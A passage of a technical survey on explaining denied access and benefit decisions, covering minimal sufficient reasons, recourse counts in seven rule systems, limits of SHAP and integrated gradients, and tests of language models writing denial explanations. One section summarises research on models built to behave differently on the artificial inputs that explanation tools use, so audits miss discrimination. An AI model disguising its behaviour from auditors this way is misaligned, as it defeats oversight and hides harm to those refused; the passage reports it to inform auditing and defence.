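Minimal sufficient reasons show when an explanation passes this test. Take every minimal sufficient reason for the denial, remove the goal features from each, and discard any set that contains one of the others. Call the remaining sets R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ. Then:

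**The explanation gives recourse exactly when Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.**

The cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason. Mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set. The analyst's reasons are {training} and {device}. Citing both facts gives her recourse, while citing only one misses the other reason.

The proof is short. If the cited facts miss one reason entirely, changing them all leaves the facts in that reason as they were, and together with the goal features those facts still force a denial. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, the remaining facts must be enough to force it, so they contain a minimal sufficient reason that the cited facts miss. Arunkumar adapts this result from earlier work in formal explanation and, since the 1980s, in fault diagnosis, and does not claim it as new theory.

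Naming one reason is never enough when the reasons have no facts in common, as in the analyst's case, but it may be enough when they overlap. Suppose another department lets everyone export except analysts whose training has lapsed and anyone with lapsed training who uses an unmanaged device. An analyst with lapsed training and an unmanaged device is denied for two reasons, {role, training} and {training, device}. Both contain training, so an explanation that gives either reason in full includes the one fact she needs to change.

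That explanation could still mislead her. If it cites her role and her training, she might arrange to become a contractor and be refused under the other rule. An explanation meets the standard of recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't identify which change. Arunkumar therefore treats recourse validity as an upper limit on how often advice succeeds. An explanation can also meet the standard easily by citing every changeable fact, so Arunkumar separately measures what share of the cited facts belong to any reason.

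The requester can't always change a fact that "may be changed". An explanation that cites the "Private" tag on Kevin's photo passes the test, even though Jane can't remove the tag. Arunkumar's stricter version also holds fixed any facts a requester can't reasonably be told to change, such as citizenship or a permanent ban. If those facts and the goal features force the denial, the honest message is that nothing the requester does will help.

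### Counting the failures in seven rule systems

The result depends only on the policy, so we can find out how often a single reason will fail without collecting explanations. Arunkumar rewrote seven published rule systems as small programs in which each fact has a fixed list of values, then went through every possible request.

Two of the systems are example policies for Cedar, covering shared documents and code repositories like those on GitHub. Another two come from Gatekeeper, which applies Open Policy Agent's rules to Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. The last three are US federal rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing.

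| Rule system | Possible requests | Denials | Denials with two or more reasons | Share of those where no single reason gives recourse | Share of those where nothing the requester can change would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar shared documents | 5,376 | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% | 15% |
| Cedar GitHub | 704 | 336 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper allowed repositories | 576 | 448 | 192 | 100% | 0% |
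| Gatekeeper privileged containers | 1,152 | 276 | 56 | 100% | 0% |
| Food assistance | 3,456 | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% | 45% |
| Student aid | 3,456 | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,304 | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% | 86% |

In six of the seven systems, when a denial has several reasons, a requester who is told only one of them almost never learns what would have to change to reverse the denial. The exception is the GitHub policy, where only 16 denials have more than one reason. In each of those, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so the user learns which fact to change from any one of them.

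The policy on privileged containers, which have extra rights over the machine they run on, shows why advice must keep the requester's goal fixed. Its rules apply when somebody creates a group of containers but not when somebody updates one, so every reason for a denial includes the fact that the request is not an update. If advice could change that fact, any single reason would be enough to tell the requester how to avoid the denial. If the requester still has to create the group, no single reason is enough in any of the 56 denials.

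When a denial has more reasons, the requester usually has to change more facts. In a sample of denials from the seven systems, the smallest successful change involved 1.9 facts on average when there were two reasons, 2.9 when there were three and 4.5 when there were four or more. GlassGate, the policy for AI agents' tools, requires fewer changes because its reasons often overlap. Its smallest successful change averaged only 2.2 facts when there were four or more reasons. Still, among its blocked requests with several reasons, addressing a single correct reason left the request blocked 70% of the time.

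These counts treat every possible request as equally common, but some real requests are more common than others. Suppose any of five independent bars can disqualify a person from a benefit. Of the 32 combinations of bars that may or may not apply, 31 lead to a denial, and 26 of those (84%) involve at least two bars. But if each bar independently applied to only 5% of applicants, only about 10% of refused applicants would face two or more. Arunkumar warns that none of the counts is a rate for real applicants. In the housing rules as rewritten, all but 12 of the 2,304 possible applications are refused.

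The finding about single reasons is more robust. If a denial's reasons share no facts, naming only one of them doesn't tell the requester everything that would have to change, no matter how common that denial is. An organisation could run the same calculation on its own policy, then check its logs to see how often such denials occur.

The choice of systems also affects the totals. Arunkumar left out another Cedar example and the Gatekeeper policies for single containers because, as rewritten, they never produced a denial with several reasons. The two Gatekeeper policies in the table allow three containers per request, each of which can break the rule separately. Arunkumar also decided which facts counted as goals and which as impossible to change, and simplified the regulations to fit a few categories. The food assistance rules, for example, cover only a person living alone.

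### Whether people do better with reasons or instructions

The calculations show which changes would work, but not what people do with the advice. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments on that question with participants recruited online.

The participants played career counsellors to students who had been refused internships. Each student had a simplified résumé with ratings of zero to five stars in four skills. A letter explained the refusal with either a counterfactual, which gave specific improvements that would have led to an acceptance, or reason codes, which listed the skills that had affected the decision most. The participant then chose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a timetable covering three semesters.

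Participants had to get each student accepted as quickly as possible, because the students were short of money. For each accepted application, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if the courses took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three. The software that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable. In some tasks, following the explanation got the student accepted in two semesters, the same as the best plan. In others, it took three semesters when two would have been enough.

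The two kinds of letter did about equally well, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to produce more acceptances. When the timetable clashed with the explanation, participants who saw reason codes found faster plans. Participants' comments suggest this was because those given feature-based explanations, such as reason codes, more often weighed success and speed together, while most of those given counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted.

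In the second experiment, showing how much each skill had mattered did not significantly improve on reason codes. In the third, showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more acceptances than reason codes, but the plans were still slower when the timetable clashed. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, even though they did well with them, so choosing an explanation by user preference would have meant choosing a less effective one.

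Software that suggests changes to access requests is likely to miss practical circumstances, such as how long a change would take. EXTree can rate getting a new laptop as easier than changing roles without any information about a six-week queue for laptops. If the policy offers several ways to gain access, a message that lists only the one rated easiest may leave out the one that suits the requester.

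The success of reason codes is less likely to carry over, because the internship decisions depended on a weighted sum of four skills. The weights were 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a student was accepted if the total was high enough. One star in the most important skill counted as much as four in the least important. Every course improved the student's chances, and a strong skill could make up for a weak one.

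Under the finance policy, the analyst can't make up for her unmanaged laptop by completing more training, and fixing only one of the two problems won't get her approved. Arunkumar describes the denials in these experiments as having a single reason and argues that the results do not extend to denials with several. A student can usefully start with the one important skill that a reason code names, but if a message names only one of two forbid rules, the analyst could fix that problem without knowing that another still blocks her request.

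### What a helpful message gives away

The message that would help the analyst most would also help someone who had stolen her password. An intruder who tries to export the file from an outside computer and reads "your laptop must be managed" learns that they need a managed laptop. If the reply is only "denied", the intruder has to guess what to change.

Giving a denied requester one reason at a time offers limited protection, because an intruder can fix the first problem, try again and read the next reason. An honest requester can do the same, but each attempt may take days of training or a wait for equipment, while the intruder may be able to change a field in the request and resubmit it in seconds. Limiting repeated attempts would slow the intruder down whatever the denial message contained.

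Counterfactuals raise a similar concern. Upadhyay and colleagues note that institutions resist revealing how their algorithms work because applicants might game them. Someone who collected enough counterfactuals could find superficial changes that secure approval, or reconstruct the whole decision rule.

Telling a denied requester too little can also weaken security. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied how system administrators deal with refused access. Many of the security errors they examined occurred when administrators changed settings by trial and error until the refusal went away, which can leave permissions far wider than anyone needed. They consider inadequate feedback a fundamental cause. An administrator who can't see which condition failed may remove several, leaving a gap that an intruder can use without help from an error message.

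Arunkumar thinks the number of reasons to disclose should depend on the setting. In access control, a full list of reasons can help an adversary probe the policy. In benefit decisions, an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may lose time and money on a new application that is bound to fail. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of benefit decisions either name every reason or state that more than one applies.

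### Whether a reader can tell that something is missing

Know, EXTree and Cue (Ghai and colleagues, 2010) all let an organisation restrict what a refusal reveals. Know and Cue do so through a meta-policy. Cue's is written in XACML, the same language as its access policies. Cue translates the access policy into Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, and uses the facts of the refused request to find which conditions failed. It reveals a failed condition only if the meta-policy allows it.

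The analyst's request shows the risk of filtering reasons after finding them. Suppose the meta-policy permits messages about training but treats the device rule as confidential. If the software checks each failed condition separately, it will tell the analyst about the training and omit the device. She will take the course and be refused again, even though each step worked as intended.

EXTree restricts the search itself. Chowdary and Sural tested a simplified visibility function, which marks each attribute value as visible or hidden. The search rejects any route that passes through a hidden value. In their example, hiding the Finance department removes the lowest-cost option, so EXTree advises the manager to lower his clearance, at a cost of 70 instead of 50. He never learns about the lower-cost change, but the advice he gets is complete, and following it would work under the permit-only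 policies that EXTree handles.

This protection can leave requesters without advice. In a test on one artificial policy, the search found advice for every request when 20% of the values were hidden, but for only 53% of requests when half were hidden and 13% when 60% were hidden. It found none when 70% or more were hidden. The average cost of the advice also rose, from 187 with everything visible to about 301 with half of the values hidden.

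An empty result from EXTree's search doesn't show whether no change would ever work, every workable change involves something hidden, or the search reached its limits too soon. The requester should give up in the first case, ask someone with more authority in the second, and ask for a longer search in the third.

A message can warn a requester that one change will not be enough, without revealing the hidden rule. For the analyst, it might read: "Your training has lapsed. At least one other condition also blocks this export, and the security office can tell you more." She then knows that the course alone will not unblock the export. An intruder who reads the same message learns that another condition exists, but not what it is.

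The warning has to depend on the case to be useful. If the software added "other conditions may apply" to every refusal, neither an intruder nor the analyst would learn anything from it. The security office also needs to see the full list of reasons to answer the analyst's question. EXTree's design allows for that because its visibility function depends on who is reading, though the tests gave every user the same view.

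## Explanations of decisions made by learned models

With a written policy, an operator can rerun the engine, see which rules matched and work out which facts determined the result. A trained model has no written rules. It calculates each decision using thousands or millions of numbers, which a training program adjusted until the outputs fitted past decisions. To explain a decision, people have to examine the calculation itself, change the inputs and see how the output changes, or fit a simpler model to the original model's behaviour.

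### Replacing the policy with a network

In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022), Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues trained neural networks to grant or deny access directly. They objected that ordinary access control relies on people to design the attributes and write the rules, and people make mistakes at both. A network can instead learn from metadata that an organisation's systems already hold, such as joining dates and access logs. Each training example contained a user, a resource, the metadata for both, and a one or a zero for each operation showing whether the user had permission. For a new request, the network outputs a probability for each operation, and the system grants the request if the probability for the requested operation exceeds 0.5.

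The researchers used ten datasets and held back a fifth of each for testing. Two came from Amazon, and software generated the other eight by inventing rules, creating users and resources to fit them, and working out who would have access. In six of those eight, the researchers hid some of the fields from the network because an organisation's records rarely contain everything relevant to a decision.

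On most of the generated datasets, the networks granted more than 95% of the requests the rules allowed and fewer than 5% of those the rules didn't allow. Rhapsody, a program that extracts readable rules from past decisions, wrongly granted few requests but approved only 20% to 85% of those it should have, depending on the dataset.

The networks had no clear advantage on the Amazon data. About 93% of the 32,769 records in the larger Amazon dataset are grants, and the networks also tended to grant access, wrongly approving a high share of the requests that Amazon had denied. In the smaller dataset, some users with identical attributes had different access, so no model could have got every case right from those attributes alone.

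In the Amazon data, an answer counts as "right" if it matches a past decision. If a manager once granted access by mistake, a network that repeated the mistake would be marked correct.

By the end of 2024, researchers had gone on to study how to update such networks, attack them and make them forget particular training examples. *Machine Learning in Access Control* still lists the lack of good public data as a major obstacle, since most available datasets are anonymised and omit information needed to reconstruct who had access to what.

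### Two explanations of one grant

In a worked example from Nobi and colleagues, a user called Dave asks to perform an operation on a resource called projectD, and the network grants the request. They explained the grant first with integrated gradients, a method that gives each input a score. It starts from a baseline input and moves towards the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how steeply the output responds to each input, and then it adds up the responses. In symbols, the score of input i is

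**IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(b + α(x − b)) dα**

where x is the request, b is the baseline, f is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the request.

For Dave's request, the highest-scoring fields were "umeta4", which describes him, and "rmeta2", which describes the resource. Software had generated the data, so the fields have no real-world meaning, and nobody could judge whether the network was right to rely on these fields. The researchers also computed scores over fifty granted requests to see which fields mattered in general. "rmeta2" again scored highest, but the top user field was "umeta2". An operator who used the general ranking to explain Dave's grant would have wrongly cited "umeta2" instead of "umeta4".

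For the second explanation, Nobi and colleagues trained a simpler model to imitate the network. The model was a decision tree, a flowchart of at most eight tests in a row, and it learned from the network's probabilities instead of the original grants and denials. Dave's path through the tree looks like an ordinary access rule, with conditions such as a field lying between 31 and 63. They describe the tree as an approximation and suggest growing it without a depth limit to get more precise rules.

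A rule from the tree explains the network's decision only if both reach that decision for the same reasons, and a high overall rate of agreement is weak evidence of that. If a network grants 93% of requests, a tree that always answered "grant" would agree with it 93% of the time but explain none of its denials.

### What access-review products tell the reviewer

Access review products mostly advise a human reviewer, and they give much simpler reasons. Microsoft's Entra ID, for example, can recommend that the reviewer deny access to anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. According to Microsoft, the software checks the last sign-in date only when the review begins. Someone who returns from long leave on the second day will therefore still appear inactive.

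Entra can also compare people by their place in the organisation chart, a method Microsoft describes as machine learning. It calculates each group member's average distance from the others in the reporting structure and recommends denying access to anyone unusually far away. In Microsoft's example, Phil works in personal care and belongs to a group called Fresh Skin, whose other three members work in cosmetics, so the software recommends removing him. A reviewer can check that reason in seconds, but Phil may be in the group because the others needed someone from personal care. The comparison also depends on accurate manager records in the company directory (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations*, 2023).

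Other products count how many similar people hold the same permission. In Ping Identity's *Recommendations*, hovering over a green icon shows the reviewer that 100% of users with similar attributes also have this access, and hovering over a red one shows that only 9% do. The customer chooses which attributes make people similar and sets the thresholds. SailPoint's *Access Recommendations* sets the threshold at 70%, so a permission that 69% of someone's peers hold gets the same negative icon as one that nobody else holds, although the reviewer can open the icon for details.

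These percentages may be entirely faithful, in that the software did count the peers and compare the result with a threshold. But they show only that a permission is common, while a review is supposed to establish whether this person still needs it.

Some settings let the system decide without a reviewer. ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID* lists an option that applies Entra's recommendations when reviewers don't respond. Bravura Security's *Peer groups, consistency calculations and automatic actions* describes certifying permissions automatically based on risk, as a remedy for reviewers too tired to pay attention. The recommendation then becomes the decision, and the only recorded reason may be that most of the user's peers have the same access.

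### Shapley values on the finance policy

For models with more complicated reasoning, the best-known attribution tool is SHAP. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and treats the inputs as the players. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the formula for input i as

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

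The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the requester's values and the others have reference values. A more intuitive way to get the same result is to switch the inputs from their reference values to the requester's values one at a time, record how much the output changes at each switch, and average each input's changes over every possible order.

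The finance policy is simple enough to do this calculation by hand. A denial scores 1 and an approval scores 0, and the baseline is a compliant analyst with current training and a managed laptop. The refused analyst has the same role as the baseline, so her role gets 0. That leaves training and device, which can be switched in two orders.

The existing policy forbids the export if either fault is present. Whichever input switches first, training or the device, raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each input's average contribution over the two orders is 0.5.

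Now suppose the department relaxes the policy so that it forbids the export only when both faults are present. The first input to switch adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each input again averages 0.5.

| | Either fault forbids export | Only both together forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither fault | 0 | 0 |
| Output with lapsed training only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with unmanaged device only | 1 | 0 |
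| Output with both faults | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of device | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the analyst has to fix | both | either one |

The same attribution fits two policies that call for opposite advice. If an analyst reads "training 0.5, device 0.5" and takes the training course, she will get her export under the relaxed policy but be refused again under the existing one.

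Integrated gradients can have the same problem. If t stands for lapsed training and d for an unmanaged device, a network could compute t + d − td for the existing policy and td for the relaxed one. Both formulas give the right answers when t and d are 0 or 1, and vary smoothly in between. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the request, the slope for training is 1 − α under the existing policy and α under the relaxed one. Both slopes integrate to 0.5, so lapsed training gets the same attribution under either policy.

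The scores also depend on the baseline, and SHAP normally averages over a set of reference cases. If those are the four possible combinations of training and device, equally weighted, the scores become 0.125 each under the existing policy and 0.375 each under the relaxed one. The two policies now give different scores because Shapley values add up to the gap between the output for this case and the average output, and denials are more common under the existing policy. Each policy's scores are still split evenly between training and device, and a reader who sees only one pair will struggle to tell from it what to advise.

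### Testing an attribution by changing the inputs

An operator can run two tests to find what the scores leave out. In the first, the operator keeps only the cited inputs, resets all others to the baseline and checks whether the decision stays the same. In the second, the operator resets only the cited inputs and checks whether the decision changes.

Applied to training alone, the first test gives the analyst lapsed training and a managed laptop, and the second gives her current training and an unmanaged one. The existing policy denies both requests because either fault is enough. The relaxed policy approves both, so the lapse alone doesn't block her, and fixing it will get the export through. These two extra queries distinguish the policies, which the Shapley values could not do.

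The tests have to vary the cited inputs separately to do this. If the operator tests training and device as a pair, keeping both produces a denial and resetting both produces an approval, whichever policy is in force. With many inputs, there are soon too many combinations to test.

Nobi and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their network. A user called Carol had no access to a resource. When the researchers copied two influential fields from Dave's record into hers, the network granted her access. Changing several of the least influential fields did not have this effect.

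They also took all 4,581 requests in the dataset that were denied for the same operation and replaced their fields one after another, most influential first, with the values from Dave's request. Replacing the first field turned about 5% of the denials into grants, and replacing the second brought the total to around a third. The share rose past half with further replacements, then fell below 40% at the sixth field.

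The top field alone therefore seldom determined the decision. The later rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the share must eventually reach 100% whatever order the fields are replaced in. Replacing every field would turn all 4,581 requests into copies of Dave's, which the network grants. To show that the scores picked out the right fields, the researchers would need to compare the scores' order with a random one, and they describe no such comparison.

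The fall at the sixth field also suggests that a network's behaviour on half-replaced records may have little to do with its behaviour on real requests, because these records describe combinations of user and resource that may never occur. Nobi and colleagues similarly suspect that the heavily altered records belong to a different distribution.

### When methods disagree, and when owners cheat

Attribution methods can disagree about the same decision. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) compared SHAP with LIME, which makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. They trained eight kinds of model on card payments, 3.49% of them fraudulent, and explained each model's output for the same transaction. For the models trained on labelled fraud, SHAP and LIME picked out similar inputs but ranked them differently,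 and the rankings also varied between models.

The benchmark was the ten most important inputs of a logistic regression, a simple model whose weights anyone can read. LIME's top ten included seven of these and SHAP's included eight. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because another model may rely on other inputs, and an explanation that correctly reported them would score lower. The logistic regression was also barely better than guessing at ranking fraud above honest payments, scoring 0.533 where guessing scores 0.5.

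Their finding that SHAP explanations can depend on the choice of reference data is more useful. They ran SHAP with only legitimate payments as the reference and then with only fraudulent ones. The explanations of simpler models stayed fairly stable, while those of random forests, boosted trees and neural networks shifted more. Image researchers can use a black picture as a neutral reference, but nobody has an equivalent for payments. People also choose cruder settings to save time. One SHAP explanation of the boosted trees took two minutes with 600 reference payments and four with 4,000, while LIME took about five seconds.

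The same problem appears well beyond fraud. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2022 studies as showing that different explanation methods tend to give widely different results. An organisation can therefore try several methods and settings and choose the explanation it likes best, without altering any of the results.

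A dishonest owner can go further and build a model that misleads the tools used to explain it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with two tools that query a model with artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble real cases. The paper's classifiers discriminated on real cases but not on inputs that looked artificial, so the explanations described the non-discriminatory behaviour. One test used COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among defendants in the United States, and measured how often each feature ranked among the top three in the explanations. The same method could allow an access model to refuse people by nationality while its explanations cited job titles.

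Researchers have since proposed defences against this attack, including *SHLIME* (2025). However, the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that an owner can keep disguising an unfair model from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself, even when outsiders can see its predictions. It also reports that detecting the disguise can be computationally intractable. When an owner has something to hide, the auditor should therefore ask for the model and the stored requests, and run the intervention tests independently.

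### What attributions cannot show even when everyone is honest

The two finance policies are a small example of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the gap between an output and its reference value and which treat sums of models consistently. Under these methods, two models from a sufficiently flexible class can receive the same attribution even though increasing an input raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Someone with only the attribution could do no better than guess which way to change the input.

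That proof concerns complex models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports failures on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. For the relaxed finance policy, one score for "lapsed training and unmanaged device" would describe the denial better than half the score for each.

Huang and Marques-Silva have spent several years on a different complaint, which is that SHAP can give the wrong input the credit. In one of the examples that Létoffé and colleagues present, a model has two yes-or-no inputs:

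- If the first input is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second input is.
- If the first is 0, the output is −½ when the second is 0 and 1½ when it is 1.

When both inputs are 1, the first input guarantees the output by itself. Yet SHAP, which averages over all four cases, gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. The 0 is arithmetically correct because setting the first input to 1 raises the average output by 0.25 if done before setting the second input and lowers it by 0.25 if done after, and the two effects cancel. SHAP measures changes in an average, so a reader who takes 0 to mean "irrelevant" will be wrong.

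Létoffé and colleagues describe a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the output, in the same sense as for a minimal sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise. An input then scores 0 only if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. They compared the top-ranked inputs under the old and new scores on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. The disagreement was large on most of the datasets, but the flower result hardly supports their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two scores.

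*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is computationally hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score with this property can be computed quickly in general. For complex models, the new tool tests sufficiency against a sample of cases and misses any counterexample outside it. The corrected scores also do not help the refused analyst. They are still 0.5 and 0.5 under both finance policies, because dividing credit between two inputs discards the information about how they combine.

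Günther and colleagues ask the broader question of whether an explanation gives its reader any information at all. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced a given decision to a less complex set, where complexity means how well the models in a set can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the decision fails this test, although it is perfectly faithful.

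Many popular methods also fail when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP, for example, is informative in this sense about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but become informative if the output can't change too sharply. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose such limits on the model or vouch for an explanation across a neighbourhood of similar cases. An access team could adopt the second idea fairly easily by stating, for example, that an explanation holds for every analyst in the department.

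### Whether to use a readable model instead

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. Günther and colleagues quote her view that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she held that an approximate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and she added that an explanation that was never wrong could replace the model. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured fields, as most access requests do.

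The decision tree that imitated Nobi and colleagues' network illustrates this. If the tree agreed with the network on every request, an organisation could deploy the tree instead, and every method for explaining written rules would work on it exactly. Otherwise, the operator would be giving some false explanations without knowing which.

The case for keeping the opaque model rests on accuracy, since post-hoc methods work with any model and nobody has to give up performance to use them. The fraud study offers some support. On a measure that combines missed fraud with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the logistic regression scored 0.55, a single decision tree 0.75, boosted trees 0.79 and the best neural network 0.84. The jump from the readable regression to the best network is large, although the single tree comes close to the boosted ones. (A tree is only readable while it is small. Eight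 levels of tests allow up to 256 different paths.)

Rudin's position looks stronger for access control. The networks' clearest advantage was on data that software had generated from rules, and an organisation with such rules could have written them down and enforced them. On Amazon's real records, the networks had no clear advantage. Nobi and colleagues suggest running a network alongside ordinary access control, perhaps in the background for monitoring, rather than replacing it straight away. Fraud is harder to capture in rules because criminals change their methods, and a rougher explanation can be enough when a model only flags payments for a person to investigate.

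### When the model has learned past over-granting

A readable model can reproduce mistakes in an organisation's past decisions just as an opaque one can, because both learn from the same records. Suppose the finance department let contractors export data during year-end and never withdrew the permission. A model trained on those records will learn that people in finance export finance data, whatever their role. When a new contractor in finance asks to export data, the model grants the request, and the attribution lists his department as the main factor.

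That attribution could pass every intervention test and still only describe the model. It gives no reason why a contractor should have the data. "Granted because department is finance" reads like a rule, but nobody in the organisation ever adopted it, and it contradicts the written policy.

Peer comparisons show the same weakness more clearly. SailPoint groups people partly by the permissions they already share. If ten engineers all kept administrator rights after a project ended, those shared rights help place them in the same peer group, and each engineer's reviewer sees that similar people have the same access. If the reviewers approve the access, it stays in the data the software uses for its next recommendation. Ping Identity's product runs its training job daily.

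The reviewer needs evidence beyond the history of grants, such as what the job requires, who approved the permission and for how long, or whether the person has ever used it. Microsoft's inactivity check provides a little of this, but someone who signs in every morning may not have used the permission under review for years.

An attribution can still be a useful lead. If the scores show that grants of a sensitive permission depend heavily on an old project code or on one manager's name, which an accuracy figure would not reveal, the operator can pull those grants for review. Whoever is responsible for the finance data then decides whether any contractor should keep the export permission.

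## Explanations written by language models

An organisation can use a language model to explain access decisions made by its policy engine, or it can have the model both make and explain the decisions. If the engine denied the finance analyst's export, anyone can check the model's explanation against the rules and the facts recorded about her. If the model made the decision, there may be no rules to rerun, and the explanation is much harder to check.

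### Models that write up an engine's decisions

Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, wrote the public-housing explanation that mentioned a family's assets but not its home. Arunkumar tested 20 models with prompts that each contained the text of a policy, one refused request and a sentence on how the rules combine, and asked for two to four sentences for the audit log. The prompts covered 60 denials from each of the seven rule systems described earlier, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one. Each model answered every prompt five times. With variations on the prompt, this produced 141,750 explanations.

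An explanation has recourse validity if changing only the facts it cites could get the same request approved. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether the explanation passed this test. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and for 95% of them the result was the same as with the automatic labels.

Larger models gave recourse more often. On denials with several reasons, five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in 92% to 99% of their explanations. Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) ranged from 44% to 97%, and eleven with 8 to 21 billion ranged from 23% to 70%. All the groups did worse as the number of reasons grew.

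| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

"Reasoning" here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On denials with several reasons, turning it on raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%, while adding less than one cited fact per explanation. The frontier models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. When Arunkumar reran three of them at high effort on the 34 denials with four or more reasons, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two points. These last figures are rough because the sample is small.

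If an organisation sends a model only the request and the word "denied", the model has to guess the rules. The effect of hiding the policy text varied by model. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the open models, gave recourse in 97% of its explanations with the text and 58% without it. On the housing rules, its rate fell from 100% to 15%. Among the small open models, the change ranged from a 19-point fall to a 29-point rise, but all of them cited the engine's actual reasons less often without the text.

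### Why checking for true reasons misses the failures

If an explanation mentions the analyst's lapsed training but not her unmanaged laptop, a reviewer who checks it against the policy will pass it as readily as one that mentions both, because both explanations are true.

Arunkumar measured how well different checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't. Each check's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so chance is 0.5. Checking whether the explanation cited a reason the engine reported scored 0.93 for the small open models on denials with one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models on denials with several reasons. Counting the facts in the explanation scored 0.75.

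Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the requester denied. For Gemma-3-12B the figure was 79%.

Explanations that covered exactly one reason in full gave recourse about as often as those that covered none (49% and 48%). This can happen when reasons overlap. If the analyst's reasons are {role, training} and {training, device}, an explanation that cites only training covers neither in full but still gives the one thing she needs to change. The GitHub policy, whose reasons share a fact, was the only one of the seven where citing a correct reason helped much in predicting recourse (a score of 0.78).

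A team that samples its explanations for accuracy could therefore get excellent results and still be sending people away with half the answer.

### Asking another model to judge

Teams often have a second language model grade text because human grading is slow and expensive. Arunkumar had three such models grade 2,800 explanations each. The models saw the policy and the case, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall.

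When the judges were asked about the truth of the explanations, they rated 84% to 89% of them 4 or 5, and their ratings separated working explanations from failing ones only slightly better than chance, with scores of 0.56 to 0.62. Asking about the outcome gave much better separation for GPT-6 Luna (0.97) and Gemma-4-31B (0.92), but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

The question about overall quality also seemed to work well, with a score of 0.95 for GPT-6 Luna, partly because the judges answered it straight after the question about the outcome. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna the questions separately, on 700 of the same explanations, its quality score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its outcome score stayed at 0.97.

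Arunkumar could tell the strong judges from the weak one because a program had already calculated the right answers. An organisation with an executable policy can do the same calculation and may not need a judge. An organisation whose policy exists only as prose might still want a judge, and could test it first on a small set of rules with known answers.

### Better prompts and computed reasons

Asking for useful advice made almost no difference when Arunkumar tested a range of prompts on three small models. The table gives the share of explanations that offered recourse when a denial had several reasons.

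| What the prompt asked for | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short explanation for the audit log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Exactly what the person would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| A short explanation naming every rule responsible | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| An explanation including the smallest successful change, which a program had computed | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| An explanation of every reason, which a program had computed | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

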